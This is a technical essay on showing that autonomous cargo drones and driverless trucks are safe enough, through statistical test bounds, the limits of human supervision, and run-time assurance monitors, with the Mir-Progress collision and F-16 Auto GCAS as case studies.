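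These hours follow from a piece of statistics called the rule of three. If a drone loses control at a constant rate of r times per hour, the chance that it completes n hours without a single loss is e^(−rn). A high rate makes a long clean run unlikely. The highest rate that still gives a clean run a 5% chance satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n per hour on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower. The bound only means that a drone with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of going n hours without a failure.

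For SAIL II, 300 test hours without a loss of control give an upper bound of one loss per 100 hours. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the files of Estonia's transport authority that uses the terms of the older SORA, gives the same rate. It assumes that control is lost less than once in 10 hours at SAIL I, less than once in 100 at SAIL II, and so on in powers of ten.

At the top of a population band, this is not strict enough to meet the target. With just under 5 people per square kilometre and 65 m² struck, one loss in 100 hours produces about 3.25 deaths per million hours, more than three times the target. The tops of the next bands exceed the target by the same factor, which suggests that the table rounds to the nearest power of ten. At 1.5 people per square kilometre, one loss in 100 hours produces about the target number of deaths. An operator near the top of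 the band who wants to show by testing alone that the drone meets the target therefore needs more test hours than EASA's minimum.

| People per km² | Tolerable rate if 100 m² struck | Failure-free hours needed | Hours needed if 65 m² struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 in 1,000 hours | 1,500 | About 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 4 in a million hours | 750,000 | About 490,000 |

A small company can fly 1,500 hours in 750 two-hour missions, which takes five months at five missions a day. One drone would have to fly day and night for 86 years to collect 750,000 hours. A hundred drones flying eight hours a day would need more than two and a half years, and none of them could lose control in that time.

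A single failure lengthens the test from 1,500 hours to almost 2,400, because the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n. This holds only if the designer leaves the drone unchanged. Usually the designer finds the fault and changes the software, so the earlier hours tested only the old version. Engineers can argue from analysis that the change affected nothing else, but not from the flight log.

### Counting landings

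Hours are a poor measure for a step that takes half a minute. The 1,500 hours include only 750 landings at the clearing. The rule of three also applies to repetitions, so 750 landings without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of one landing in 250.

Whether that is good enough depends on the people waiting. Suppose that four recipients stand somewhere in a 20 m by 20 m square and the drone covers about 10 m² as it comes straight down. If it lands in the wrong part of the square, it hits 0.1 people on average. SORA's target may not cover the recipients, but an operator could reasonably give them the same protection. That would allow two deaths per million two-hour missions. If every hit is fatal and the landing accounts for all of those deaths, it may go wrong once in 50,000 attempts.

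To show this by testing, the operator needs 150,000 landings without a failure, which would take 41 years at ten a day. The landing needs 200 times the 1,500 test hours that were enough for the flight over the forest. These figures are rough, because not every touch would kill and recipients tend to step back, but no plausible correction would make up a 200-fold difference.

Adding a separate monitor reduces the testing needed. If the monitor stops 99 of every 100 bad landings, the landing program can fail as often as once in 500 attempts, and 1,500 landings without a failure are enough to show that it meets this limit. To confirm the monitor's 99% rate, the tester can set up 300 deliberately bad approaches, all of which the monitor must stop. The two tests take 1,800 trials instead of 150,000. Each result has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.

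This saving depends on testing the monitor with bad approaches that resemble the landing program's real mistakes. If the program typically errs by landing in tall grass that hides a ditch, but the tester sends the monitor only towards steep slopes, 300 successes are little evidence that it can detect ditches. A physical barrier that keeps recipients away from the landing area until the rotors stop would reduce the risk without relying on statistics.

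### One truck fleet's 23,500 hours

Few operators of driverless vehicles away from public roads publish enough hours to test the method on. One exception is a fleet that carries sand to oil wells in Texas and New Mexico with software from the American company Kodiak. By 31 March 2026, its trucks had logged more than 23,500 hours of paid driverless operation, according to Kodiak (2026).

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin* (2026) attributes all the hours to the first quarter of 2026, but Kodiak describes them as a cumulative total, 120% above the total at the end of 2025. Kodiak's description implies about 10,700 hours before the quarter and 12,800 during it.

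Kodiak does not appear to have published a failure count for these hours, and without one the total gives no upper bound on the failure rate. The table shows how much the bound depends on that count.

| Failures in 23,500 hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7,800 hours |
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 hours |
| 3 | 1 in 3,000 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 1,400 hours |

The company would also have to define what counts as a failure before the test begins, because afterwards it is tempting to reclassify one as a delay. The definition would need to distinguish a delay, such as when a truck stops because dust covers a sensor, from a loss of control, such as when a truck leaves the track with its brakes off.

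Even with a perfect record, Kodiak's driverless trucks would have far too few hours to meet the strictest requirement here. Their total is about 3% of the 750,000 hours in the suburban example, and at the pace of early 2026 they would need another 14 years to reach that figure. The total does come close to the 30,000 hours that SAIL IV would require if the pattern of EASA's test hours continued, and the trucks accumulated it in about 16 months, starting in December 2024. EASA's cut-off therefore looks like a judgement about how many hours a drone designer can fly before approval. A large fleet could collect the required hours, but mostly while already in service.

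### Where testing runs out

Adding test vehicles does not shorten testing enough for the strictest targets. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand vehicles running day and night would take 34 years, and the designers could not change the software during that time.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in a 1993 paper on why it is infeasible to quantify the reliability of life-critical software. They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, then extend the curve. But confirming that the curve still holds at one failure in a billion hours takes as long as the original test, because someone has to run the system long enough to observe that rate.

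The other shortcut is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the first program's failures involve a situation that also defeats the second, both fail together once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Testing each program alone would not reveal this overlap. To measure it directly, testers have to run the pair for about as long as they would test a single system with the same target failure rate.

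The landing monitor avoids part of this problem because the tester creates the bad approaches instead of waiting for them to occur. Its target is also much lower. Deliberate tests can show that a monitor catches 99% of known kinds of error, but not that it catches all but one in a million, or that the list of errors is complete.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in a paper on validating "ultrahigh dependability". If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, then after n failure-free hours the chance of another m failure-free hours is n/(n + m). A vehicle with 1,500 failure-free hours therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 1,500 without a failure. For a 95% chance of completing another 1,000, it would first need 19,000 failure-free hours.

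They also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, the record of earlier products and mathematical proof. All of it can raise confidence, but they did not believe it could justify the most extreme reliability claims. Fleets have grown since 1993, so operators can now demonstrate slightly lower failure rates. A very large operator can show a rate of a few failures per million hours, though a company with a dozen drones still cannot.

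### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three doesn't use anything known about a drone before its first test flight. A drone from an experienced manufacturer and one built in a garage get the same bound after the same number of failure-free hours, which seems to waste useful information.

Bayesian statistics can use knowledge from before the test. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and updates it as test hours accumulate. But nobody can defend the whole prior, and the part they can't defend often determines the result.

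With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to defend only one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this drone loses control no more than 2 times in 10,000 hours". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

For the forest route, the limit is 2 losses in 1,000 hours, ten times the rate in the assessor's statement. The least favourable prior places the 90% exactly at the stated rate, since any lower rate would make a clean test easier to explain. It places the remaining 10% just above the limit, where a drone is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. If c is the initial confidence, g the stated rate and L the limit, the confidence after n clean hours is at least

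c·e^(−gn) ÷ [c·e^(−gn) + (1 − c)·e^(−Ln)]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − c)/c] ÷ (L − g)

The table uses a stated rate ten times better than the limit in each case.

| Starting point | Clean hours at 5 people per km² | Clean hours at 2,500 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confident | About 415 | About 208,000 |
| 50% confident | About 1,640 | About 818,000 |
| Rule of three | 1,500 | 750,000 |

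Strong earlier evidence cuts the test by almost three-quarters. Weak evidence produces a longer test than the rule of three, because the method assigns the assessor's doubts to the failure rates that testing is least able to rule out. If the assessor can vouch only for the limit, so that g equals L, failure-free hours add nothing, because a drone just inside the limit would produce practically the same record as one just outside it.

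The method is therefore most useful when engineers have aimed for much higher reliability than required and can explain why they succeeded. They may have failure data from thousands of parts similar to the drone's motors and batteries, but they have far less evidence about a network trained to recognise safe landing spots, so a claim of 90% confidence would be hard to support. The evidence for the claim must also be separate from the test hours, or the assessor counts the same flights twice. Even with 90% confidence, the suburban route requires 208,000 hours.

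### When the hours stop counting

All these calculations assume that future conditions will resemble those in the test. That assumption is hard to meet for the cargo drone, because the weather changes with the season and every new clearing is different.

Conditions can vary during the test, but their proportions must match those in operation. Suppose that 30 of the 1,500 clean hours were in fog. For fog alone, the upper bound on the loss rate is 3/30, or one loss in 10 hours. This matters little while fog makes up 2% of the flying. If autumn raises the share to 20%, the test does not rule out 2 losses in 100 hours from fog alone, ten times the tolerable rate. An operator should therefore log hours by wind, visibility, load and type of clearing as well as in total.

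EASA's conditions for using test hours address much of this. The tests must fully represent the intended operation, including its limits and combinations of those limits. They must use the same procedures and crew training as the real flights, and the operator must maintain the drone as the designer did during testing. If a drone's configuration differs from the tested one, its designer must confirm that the results still apply. EASA also wants an acceptable number of aircraft in the test and limits on the life of parts that wear out. Flying 300 new drones for one hour each, for example, would not reveal that a bearing fails after 200 hours.

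Trucks face the same problem when they move to different roads. Kodiak expects the sand fleet to start using public roads in early 2027. Driving on private oilfield tracks provides little evidence about how the trucks will handle pedestrians or junctions, no matter how many hours they log.

If a person supervises the tests and sometimes takes over, a log without accidents reflects how the drone and the person perform together. An operator who wants to use those hours to justify an unchecked step therefore has to count every intervention that prevented a loss of control as a failure. Some interventions will have been unnecessary, and the operator needs a simulation or an honest argument to decide which. With three necessary interventions in 1,500 hours, the bound is about one loss of control in 190 hours, which misses the forest target even though there were no crashes.

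The model doesn't fit hostile interference. Someone who jams satellite positioning chooses the time and place, so a thousand hours without jamming don't show how often it will happen. EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements from the European version of SORA because it judged them disproportionate, and it particularly recommends a vulnerability assessment only above SAIL III. The cargo drone, at SAIL II, is below that level, even though it navigates by satellite. Its operator can still test how the drone responds by blocking the signal over empty ground. EASA has not yet set general rules for crediting such induced-failure tests, so the operator has to propose them case by case.

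## When a human check adds safety

Four of the cargo drone's fourteen steps depend on a person. Staff at the base secure the load and enter the route while the drone is still on the pad. For the other two steps, choosing the landing spot and restarting the rotors, the drone is 72 km away and the remote supervisor has only a camera picture, a few measurements and a data link.

To stop an error, a remote supervisor must have information that reveals it, notice it, have time to act, have a control that changes the outcome, and judge the situation better than the machine does. The check fails if any of these five conditions is not met. For example, a supervisor with perfect eyesight can't find a ditch in a picture of tall grass, and a button that orders an immediate landing doesn't help when the ground below is unsafe.

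### How many errors a person lets through

As probabilities, the conditions multiply:

share of errors caught = right information × notices it × enough time × working control × right decision

Each factor is the chance that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. If the link is up 90% of the time and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors that reach the screen, the check stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of errors, and 28% get through. Even if all five factors were 95%, 23% would get through.

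A supervisor who stops 72% of bad landings is a much weaker check than the 99% landing monitor described earlier, which allowed the landing program to fail once in 500 attempts. With this supervisor, the program could fail no more than once in 14,000 attempts, and the operator would need 42,000 test landings without a failure to show that the program meets this limit.

The 90% link uptime is an average over the whole flight, so it can also be too high for landings. If hills around the clearing block the signal during half of landings, 60% of landing errors get through. The 80% catch rate can be too high as well, because a supervisor who looks at the same picture as the landing software may well miss the same ditch. The operator should therefore measure the catch rate on the software's own mistakes.

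A lost link does less damage if the drone needs human approval to descend, because without a link it takes the cargo home. Under live supervision, it carries on when the link drops, and nobody catches its errors. Assume, as before, that the link works 90% of the time and the human catches 80% of bad choices when it does. Requiring approval then cuts the share of bad choices that end in a bad landing from 28% to 18%, but one delivery in ten fails because the link is down.

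Human supervisors can also cause accidents by interrupting a machine that is working correctly. Suppose a landing program makes an error that would cause an accident once in 500 landings, and a supervisor prevents 72% of these accidents, or 1.44 per 1,000 landings. The supervisor also wrongly aborts one good landing in 100, and one in 20 of the resulting sudden climbs ends in an accident. That adds about 0.5 accidents per 1,000 landings, so the check still makes landings safer overall. But if engineers improve the program until it errs once in 5,000 landings, the supervisor prevents only 0.144 accidents per 1,000 and still causes about 0.5, so landings would be safer without the supervisor.

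A human check is safest where a mistaken "no" does little harm. If the supervisor wrongly rejects a landing spot while the drone is hovering with enough energy to get home, the recipients miss a delivery. But a mistaken command in the last metres of the descent could injure them.

### Seconds available and seconds needed

A drone that flies at 20 m/s and detects an obstacle 100 m away would reach it in 5 seconds. If the drone brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so the supervisor has 2.5 seconds before braking must begin.

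The link uses up part of that time. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 km above the equator, so a picture takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to it and down to the base, and the command takes as long to return. Video compression and ground networks add more delay. Satellites in low orbit cut the travel time to hundredths of a second, but the other delays remain. If the link takes half a second, the supervisor has 2 seconds left to see the obstacle, understand it and press the control.

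Most measurements of how fast people take over come from driving simulators. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers resumed control of an automated car at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds. People react faster when they have to, and the mean was about 2.7 seconds in a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, which covered 129 studies and many urgent situations.

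Even that is longer than the 2 seconds the supervisor has. Drivers sit in the car and look at the road ahead, while a supervisor with several drones first has to find the right one on the screen, so the times for drones are probably longer than these driving times.

Slowing down helps more than training could. The table assumes the same 100 m detection range, braking and link delay.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time left for the supervisor |
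|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 2 seconds |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | About 8 seconds |
| 5 m/s | About 3 m | About 19 seconds |

At 5 m/s, however, the 72 km flight would take four hours, so an operator can use this remedy only near the clearing.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

These takeover times are measured from when an alarm sounds. Without an alarm, the supervisor has to notice the error, and people get worse at this within half an hour. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this decline in experiments for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948. His subjects watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and did not recover over the rest of the two-hour session.

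Mackworth's pointer made 24 double steps an hour. A reliable drone may go hundreds of hours without an error that needs a person, so its supervisor has far fewer events to watch for. But a supervisor's work is more varied than watching a dial, so the laboratory figures may not apply directly.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test. Researchers at Oregon State University had six pilots from the delivery company Wing supervise drones in a simulator, using the company's own control screens. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with about 30 drones in the air and the second with an average of 76 and a maximum of 96. Crewed aircraft came near the drones twice in each session, and near the end the weather became bad enough that the pilots should have paused all new flights.

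Supervising more drones did not overload the pilots. Sensors for heart rate, breathing, eye movement and muscle activity showed that their workload stayed in the normal range, with occasional dips into underload. The pilots interacted with their screens about 22% less in the busier session and correctly answered more than 92% of the questions about the situation. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones makes a pilot perform worse.

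The weather results are less reassuring. In the first session, a line of coded text showed the wind rising from 12 to 22 knots. The researchers had told the pilots roughly when to expect an update. More than two minutes after it appeared, four of the six pilots had not reacted, and three still had not at the next question, three and a half minutes later. This was the only event in the hour that required the pilots to intervene. The 92% figure obscures this failure because most questions were about whether the pilot expected to change anything soon, and the right answer was nearly always no.

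The pilots did better in the second session, probably because they had learned what to look for. They all supervised the larger fleet in that session, so practice may have masked some of the effect of the extra drones. Six pilots are too few for a firm conclusion, and Wing, which supplied the pilots and the simulator, would benefit if each pilot were allowed to supervise more drones. The study is good evidence that one person can watch a large, highly automated fleet on an uneventful day. It did not test whether that person could rescue a single drone, because it left out the command to land immediately.

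The simplest remedy is to have software compare the wind with a limit and pause the flights, or at least sound an alarm, instead of relying on the supervisor to notice. The supervisor is then free to make the decisions that can't be reduced to a limit.

### Why the permitted number varies so much

Regulators and companies often express human supervision as a ratio of people to vehicles. The published ratios are hard to compare:

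| Source of the figure | Drones per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Project for the US aviation regulator, the FAA | Up to 6 | Simulation and flight tests, with a separate control device for each drone |
| Wing's operations in early 2025 | 16 | Permission for one highly automated type of drone |
| Wing pilots at Oregon State | 76 on average | Simulator, with no drone needing individual rescue |

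The first two figures come from *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on staffing small drones. The paper stresses that any ratio depends on what happens when a drone needs help.

Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at the same time, but each supervisor monitored only one. The evidence on supervising more than one comes from simulations and static screen mock-ups. Operators said they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine work. The researchers believed that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display. A consultant in the audience took this to mean that more than four is a problem, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator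 has to do.

Politowicz (2023) reports that participants generally rated the NASA control software highly for usability, but those ratings do not measure whether participants could run ten aircraft with it.

More recent work also suggests that workload depends on more than the number of drones. A NASA working group found in July 2025 that communication demands changed workload more than the number of drones did (DRONELIFE, 2026). Samantha Emerson, who leads the research contract, also lists nearby air traffic and the size of the area as factors. Lacher (2025), writing for a NASA subgroup on the same problem, says that more research and testing is needed before anyone can recommend how to integrate such operations safely into airspace shared with other aircraft.

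### The queue for the supervisor

The cargo drone requests approval twice in each two-hour mission, once before landing and once before restarting its rotors. Twenty such drones send one supervisor about 20 requests an hour. If each request takes 2 minutes, the supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour (67%).

That seems to leave plenty of time, but the requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, their handling times vary randomly around the 2-minute average, and the supervisor takes them in order, the mean wait is

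mean wait = busy share × time per request ÷ (1 − busy share)

For 20 drones, this gives 0.67 × 2 ÷ 0.33, or about 4 minutes before the supervisor even looks at the request. The wait grows quickly as the supervisor's spare time runs out:

| Drones | Busy share | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.4 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
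| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 55% |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

If a drone can hover for 5 minutes before it has to fly home, and the operator accepts that one delivery in 20 will fail because the wait is too long, one supervisor can serve eight drones. Handling landing requests first helps, since a drone on the ground with its rotors off can wait. With 20 drones, this reduces the mean wait for a landing request to 2 minutes, while the mean wait for a restart request is 6 minutes.

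The formula slightly overestimates the mean wait because a drone that is already waiting can't send another request. Correcting for this gives a mean wait of about 2.5 minutes for 20 drones. But the formula also assumes that requests are unrelated, which isn't true in bad weather. If a storm makes all 20 drones request help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes.

Longer tasks cause similar problems. Scheff and colleagues include an invented scenario in which one person runs ten drones that look for wildfires. A battery problem on one drone takes 3 minutes to resolve, and an aircraft that strays into the area takes 10. These times are assumptions. If the cargo drones' requests took 3 minutes each, 20 drones would keep the supervisor busy all the time, and the queue would never clear. During a 10-minute emergency, about three more requests would arrive.

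Wing's pilots could watch 76 drones because the drones rarely needed help. If a drone needs 2 minutes of help once in 100 hours, 76 of them occupy the supervisor for only about a minute and a half per hour. With so little to do, the supervisor's problem is boredom and fading skill rather than a queue of requests. Scheff and colleagues suggest training operators regularly in simulators and having them work on improving the system between incidents.

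The time a person needs to act also includes any wait before they are free. In the earlier light aircraft example, the supervisor had nine seconds to spare, so the check fails if they are in the middle of a 2-minute request from another drone.

### Progress M-34 and the space station Mir

On 25 June 1997, the uncrewed cargo ship Progress M-34 hit the Russian space station Mir while the cosmonaut Vasili Tsibliyev was steering it towards the station by remote control. He was on board Mir and had a working video link.

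Progress ships normally docked automatically, guided by a radar system called Kurs. Kurs came from Ukraine and had become too expensive for Russia, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*. Russian controllers wanted to know whether a crew could instead use the manual backup from much farther away than usual.

The first test, in March, had nearly ended in a collision. Tsibliyev got no picture on his screen, and the ship passed Mir at a distance the crew guessed was between 30 and 200 m. *Collision in Space*, a human-factors paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, reports that engineers suspected the Kurs radar had interfered with the video. Controllers therefore switched the radar off for the second test, which removed the risk of interference but also the readings of distance and closing speed.

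Tsibliyev took over at 6 km. The ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5 m/s. He had to judge the ship's distance from Mir by how many grid squares the station filled on a small screen. Under ideal conditions, a person can detect a 5% change in speed from such an image, but this picture had low contrast and clouds moving behind the station. By the time he realised the ship was too fast, it was about 250 m away, with a minute left. He braked and steered, but the ship struck Mir's Spektr module at about 3 m/s and punctured its hull.

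Simulations after the accident showed that several other manoeuvres, or no final manoeuvre at all, would have avoided the collision. The operator had a minute to act and a working control, but he lacked the measurements he needed to choose the right manoeuvre.

The parties disagreed about the cause. *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR* (Ryumin, 1997) gives the view of Energia, the company that ran Mir, that the main cause was the commander's failure to follow procedures. A joint US-Russian commission found no single cause. Its account in NASA's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* lists the missing distance data, poor test planning, fatigue, weaker brakes than normal, and five and a half months without docking practice. (*Collision in Space* puts the gap at four months.) Mir was also out of radio contact with mission control at the time.

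The commission's explanation is more convincing. Energia had an interest in blaming the pilot, and other cosmonauts who later tried similar approaches in a simulator also missed the docking port or hit the station. The only one who braked successfully did so partly by ignoring the instructions. However, many of the simulator runs made the ship harder to control than it probably was on the day, which weakens this evidence.

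No automatic system was steering the ship, so Tsibliyev was more like a supervisor who takes over after the automation has stopped than one who checks its work. The commission recommended a laser rangefinder, a display of distance and closing speed, a simulator on board, and no further experimental dockings outside radio contact. The equivalent for the cargo drone is to send the supervisor the measured slope and the drone's height along with the picture of the clearing. If the link can't carry those measurements, the supervisor's approval is mostly a guess.

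### What people can do that the machine can't

The same accident is also one of the better arguments for keeping people. The collision set Mir spinning, and ground controllers needed to know how fast. The American astronaut Michael Foale estimated the rate by holding his thumb up to the stars at a window. He and a crewmate radioed the estimate to controllers, who fired Mir's engines and stopped the spin, as NASA recounts. No engineer had written a procedure for this. The crew also sealed off the punctured module in 11 minutes. They had about 28 minutes before they would have had to abandon the station.

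An automated system handles situations that its designers foresaw or that resemble its training data, while a person can also recognise that something makes no sense and invent a response. In the clearing, the recipients might have lit a signal fire on the only level spot, or they might be waving their arms to warn the drone away. Nobody can test the system on every such case, because nobody can list them all in advance.

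Unlike a remote supervisor, Foale was on the spot, had a window, and knew the station from weeks of living in it. He also needed minutes to improvise, which a drone may not have. The argument is therefore much stronger for a person whom the drone can consult while it waits safely than for one who has to improvise during a descent.

Some decisions also involve weighing one person's interests against another's. Suppose the drone carries medicine for a patient who may die without it, and the only usable spot is closer to a group of people than the operator's rule allows. Software can apply the rule, and engineers could write a more complicated one, but somebody still has to decide how much risk to the bystanders is justified to save the patient. A supervisor can make that decision knowing the facts of the case, and can perhaps ask the people to move.

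EASA wants regulators to ask who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced, and some laws require a human in charge. If the drone injures someone, the family can reasonably expect a person to answer for it. That person need not watch the flight and can be the manager who approved the clearing, the software and the limits, because those decisions mattered most and the manager had enough time to think them through.

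Naming a supervisor who had no real chance to intervene can obscure who is responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Energia's account of the Mir collision is a fairly good example. An operator who lists a supervisor as responsible for the last three seconds of a landing sets that person up to take the blame in the same way.

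### Which steps deserve the supervisor's attention

Human checks are most valuable when the vehicle has time to wait for a supervisor to become available and decide, when it seldom needs to request a check, and when the right decision depends on context the software may not have, such as why people are standing in a clearing. They work poorly for rare errors that the supervisor has to spot without an alert, because attention fades.

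Restarting the rotors suits a human check well. If the cameras leave a blind spot, the supervisor can ask the recipients to step into view before approving the restart. Choosing a landing spot suits a human check if the drone has spare energy for hovering and sends the measurements the supervisor needs. Planning decisions suit it best because staff at the base make them without needing a link to the drone.

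Steps that are fast, frequent or dependent on a communications link at the critical moment need a safeguard other than a human check. Avoiding a light aircraft, touching down and stopping the rotors each leave a person seconds at most to respond when other requests compete for their attention. Holding the route against the wind takes constant small corrections, which would occupy a supervisor full-time. For these steps, the operator can slow the vehicle down, remove the hazard or install a second system on board.

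## When a second system can take the place of a person

Seven of the cargo drone's fourteen steps need a second system because a supervisor would react too late or might have no link to the drone. The second system has to measure the danger, respond safely, and not fail for the same reason as the first. Engineers have a standard design for measuring and responding, but it is harder to show that the two systems fail for different reasons.

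### The parts of run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex function, has its own aviation standard, F3269-21. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), to give the standard its full name, comes from an American standards body. It describes one unverified part and four verified ones:

| Part | What it does | On the cargo drone | Verified to a high standard? |
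|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work | A learned program that steers around hills and gusts | Not necessarily |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other verified parts use it | Compares the satellite position with the motion sensors | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and decides who controls the aircraft | Compares position and speed with the limits of the route | Yes |
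| Switch | Passes on one set of commands | Connects either the learned program or the backup to the autopilot | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Turns the drone back towards the middle of the route | Yes |

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, write in *ASTM F3269* that the four verified parts need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed on its own. If a wrong turn could kill someone, the monitor has to meet the requirements for software whose failure could be fatal. The designer saves work because a program that compares a position with a line on a map is far smaller than one that has learned to fly. The autopilot and motors need their own evidence, since the recovery function relies on them too.

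The design also makes software updates easier. Earlier test hours normally lose their value when the landing software changes, but if a separate monitor keeps the drone safe, the evidence for the monitor can remain valid. ASTM lists the ability to make such upgrades after certification among the design's benefits.

If the monitor relies on a false position, it will let the drone leave the route, so the input manager has to detect the error first. Consistency checks can also reject correct sensor readings, which has led to the loss of at least one Moon lander.

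Designers must then show what Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. For every condition in which the complex function may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition. For four of the drone's steps, this might look as follows:

| Step | What the monitor measures | Recovery | What can still go wrong |
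|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Stay on the route | Distance to the edge | Turn back towards the middle | The map lacks a new mast |
| 7. Turn back if energy falls short | Energy left and energy needed to get home | Fly home | Both systems use the same faulty battery gauge |
| 9. Descend and touch down | Slope, obstacles and rate of descent | Climb away | Grass hides a ditch |
| 11. Release the cargo | Weight on the landing gear | Keep the latch locked | The wrong person takes the load |

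The monitor covers the descent only until the last few metres, when the drone can no longer climb away in time. A better monitor doesn't help there, so the operator has to slow the descent, keep people out of the area or build landing gear that tolerates a bad touchdown.

The standard also allows a human to act as the recovery function. In one of its examples, the pilot of an aircraft with a learning autopilot serves as a second backup by disengaging the autopilot or taking the controls. The cargo drone's supervisor could do this only with a working link and enough time, and the second system is there for cases where either is missing.

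### Working out when the drone must turn

A monitor that waits until the drone reaches the edge of its route has waited too long. It has to switch while there is still room for the recovery:

switching distance = speed × delay + distance needed to turn + position error

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a comparison of the standard's two editions, includes an older breakdown of the delay into the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide and the time before the recovery begins.

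Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards the edge of its route, with a village beyond. Sensing and deciding take half a second and rolling into the turn takes another second, so the drone covers 30 m before it starts to turn. If it banks at 30 degrees, the radius of the turn is

r = v² ÷ (g × tan 30°) = 400 ÷ (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 71 m

After a quarter circle, the drone is one radius closer to the edge and flying parallel to it. With a 10 m allowance for position error, the monitor must switch about 110 m before the edge, or 5.5 seconds before the drone would cross it.

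A wind of 5 m/s towards the village makes this worse. It raises the drone's ground speed to 25 m/s and keeps pushing the drone towards the village during the turn, so the drone must turn about 104 degrees before it stops getting closer. In the last column, a supervisor replaces the monitor and needs ten seconds to notice and decide, over a link with a one-second delay each way.

| | Monitor, still air | Monitor, wind towards the edge | Supervisor, same wind |
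|---|---|---|---|
| Distance during the delay | 30 m | 38 m | 325 m |
| Distance to turn | 71 m | 101 m | 101 m |
| Position error | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Total | About 110 m | About 150 m | About 440 m |

A route supervised by a person therefore needs almost 300 m more room on that side. This matters little over empty forest, but it may rule out a flight through a valley with houses on both slopes.

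A fixed distance of 150 m can make the monitor step in earlier than necessary. If the edge is 200 m from the middle of the route, the monitor steps in whenever the drone strays more than 50 m, even if it is drifting slowly. With a heading error of 5 degrees in still air, the drone approaches the edge at only 1.7 m/s, and a distance of 13 m would be enough, most of it to allow for position error. The standard permits limits that change with the situation, but the monitor then depends on the measured heading as well as the position, so there is more to verify.

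The designer must also decide when the backup should hand control back to the learned program. If it does so as soon as the drone is a metre inside the limit, the learned program may steer straight out again, and control passes back and forth. Waiting until the drone is back in the middle of the route prevents this. If the drone crosses the limit a second time, the backup could keep control for the rest of the flight.

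Some monitors end the flight instead of handing control back. In a German Aerospace Center cargo-drone study that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the monitor does this if the drone crosses the edge, so that it can't reach a populated area. This method is simple and hard to defeat, but under SORA an unplanned termination counts as a loss of control, while a successful turn does not. Termination is therefore best as a last resort outside the turning limit.

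### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best-documented example of such a monitor is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters, which checks a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

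*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in a US Air Force magazine, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn. The instructor, watching from another jet, called "recover" over the radio but had no control over the student's jet. The student was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive.

Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 560 pull-ups, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014.

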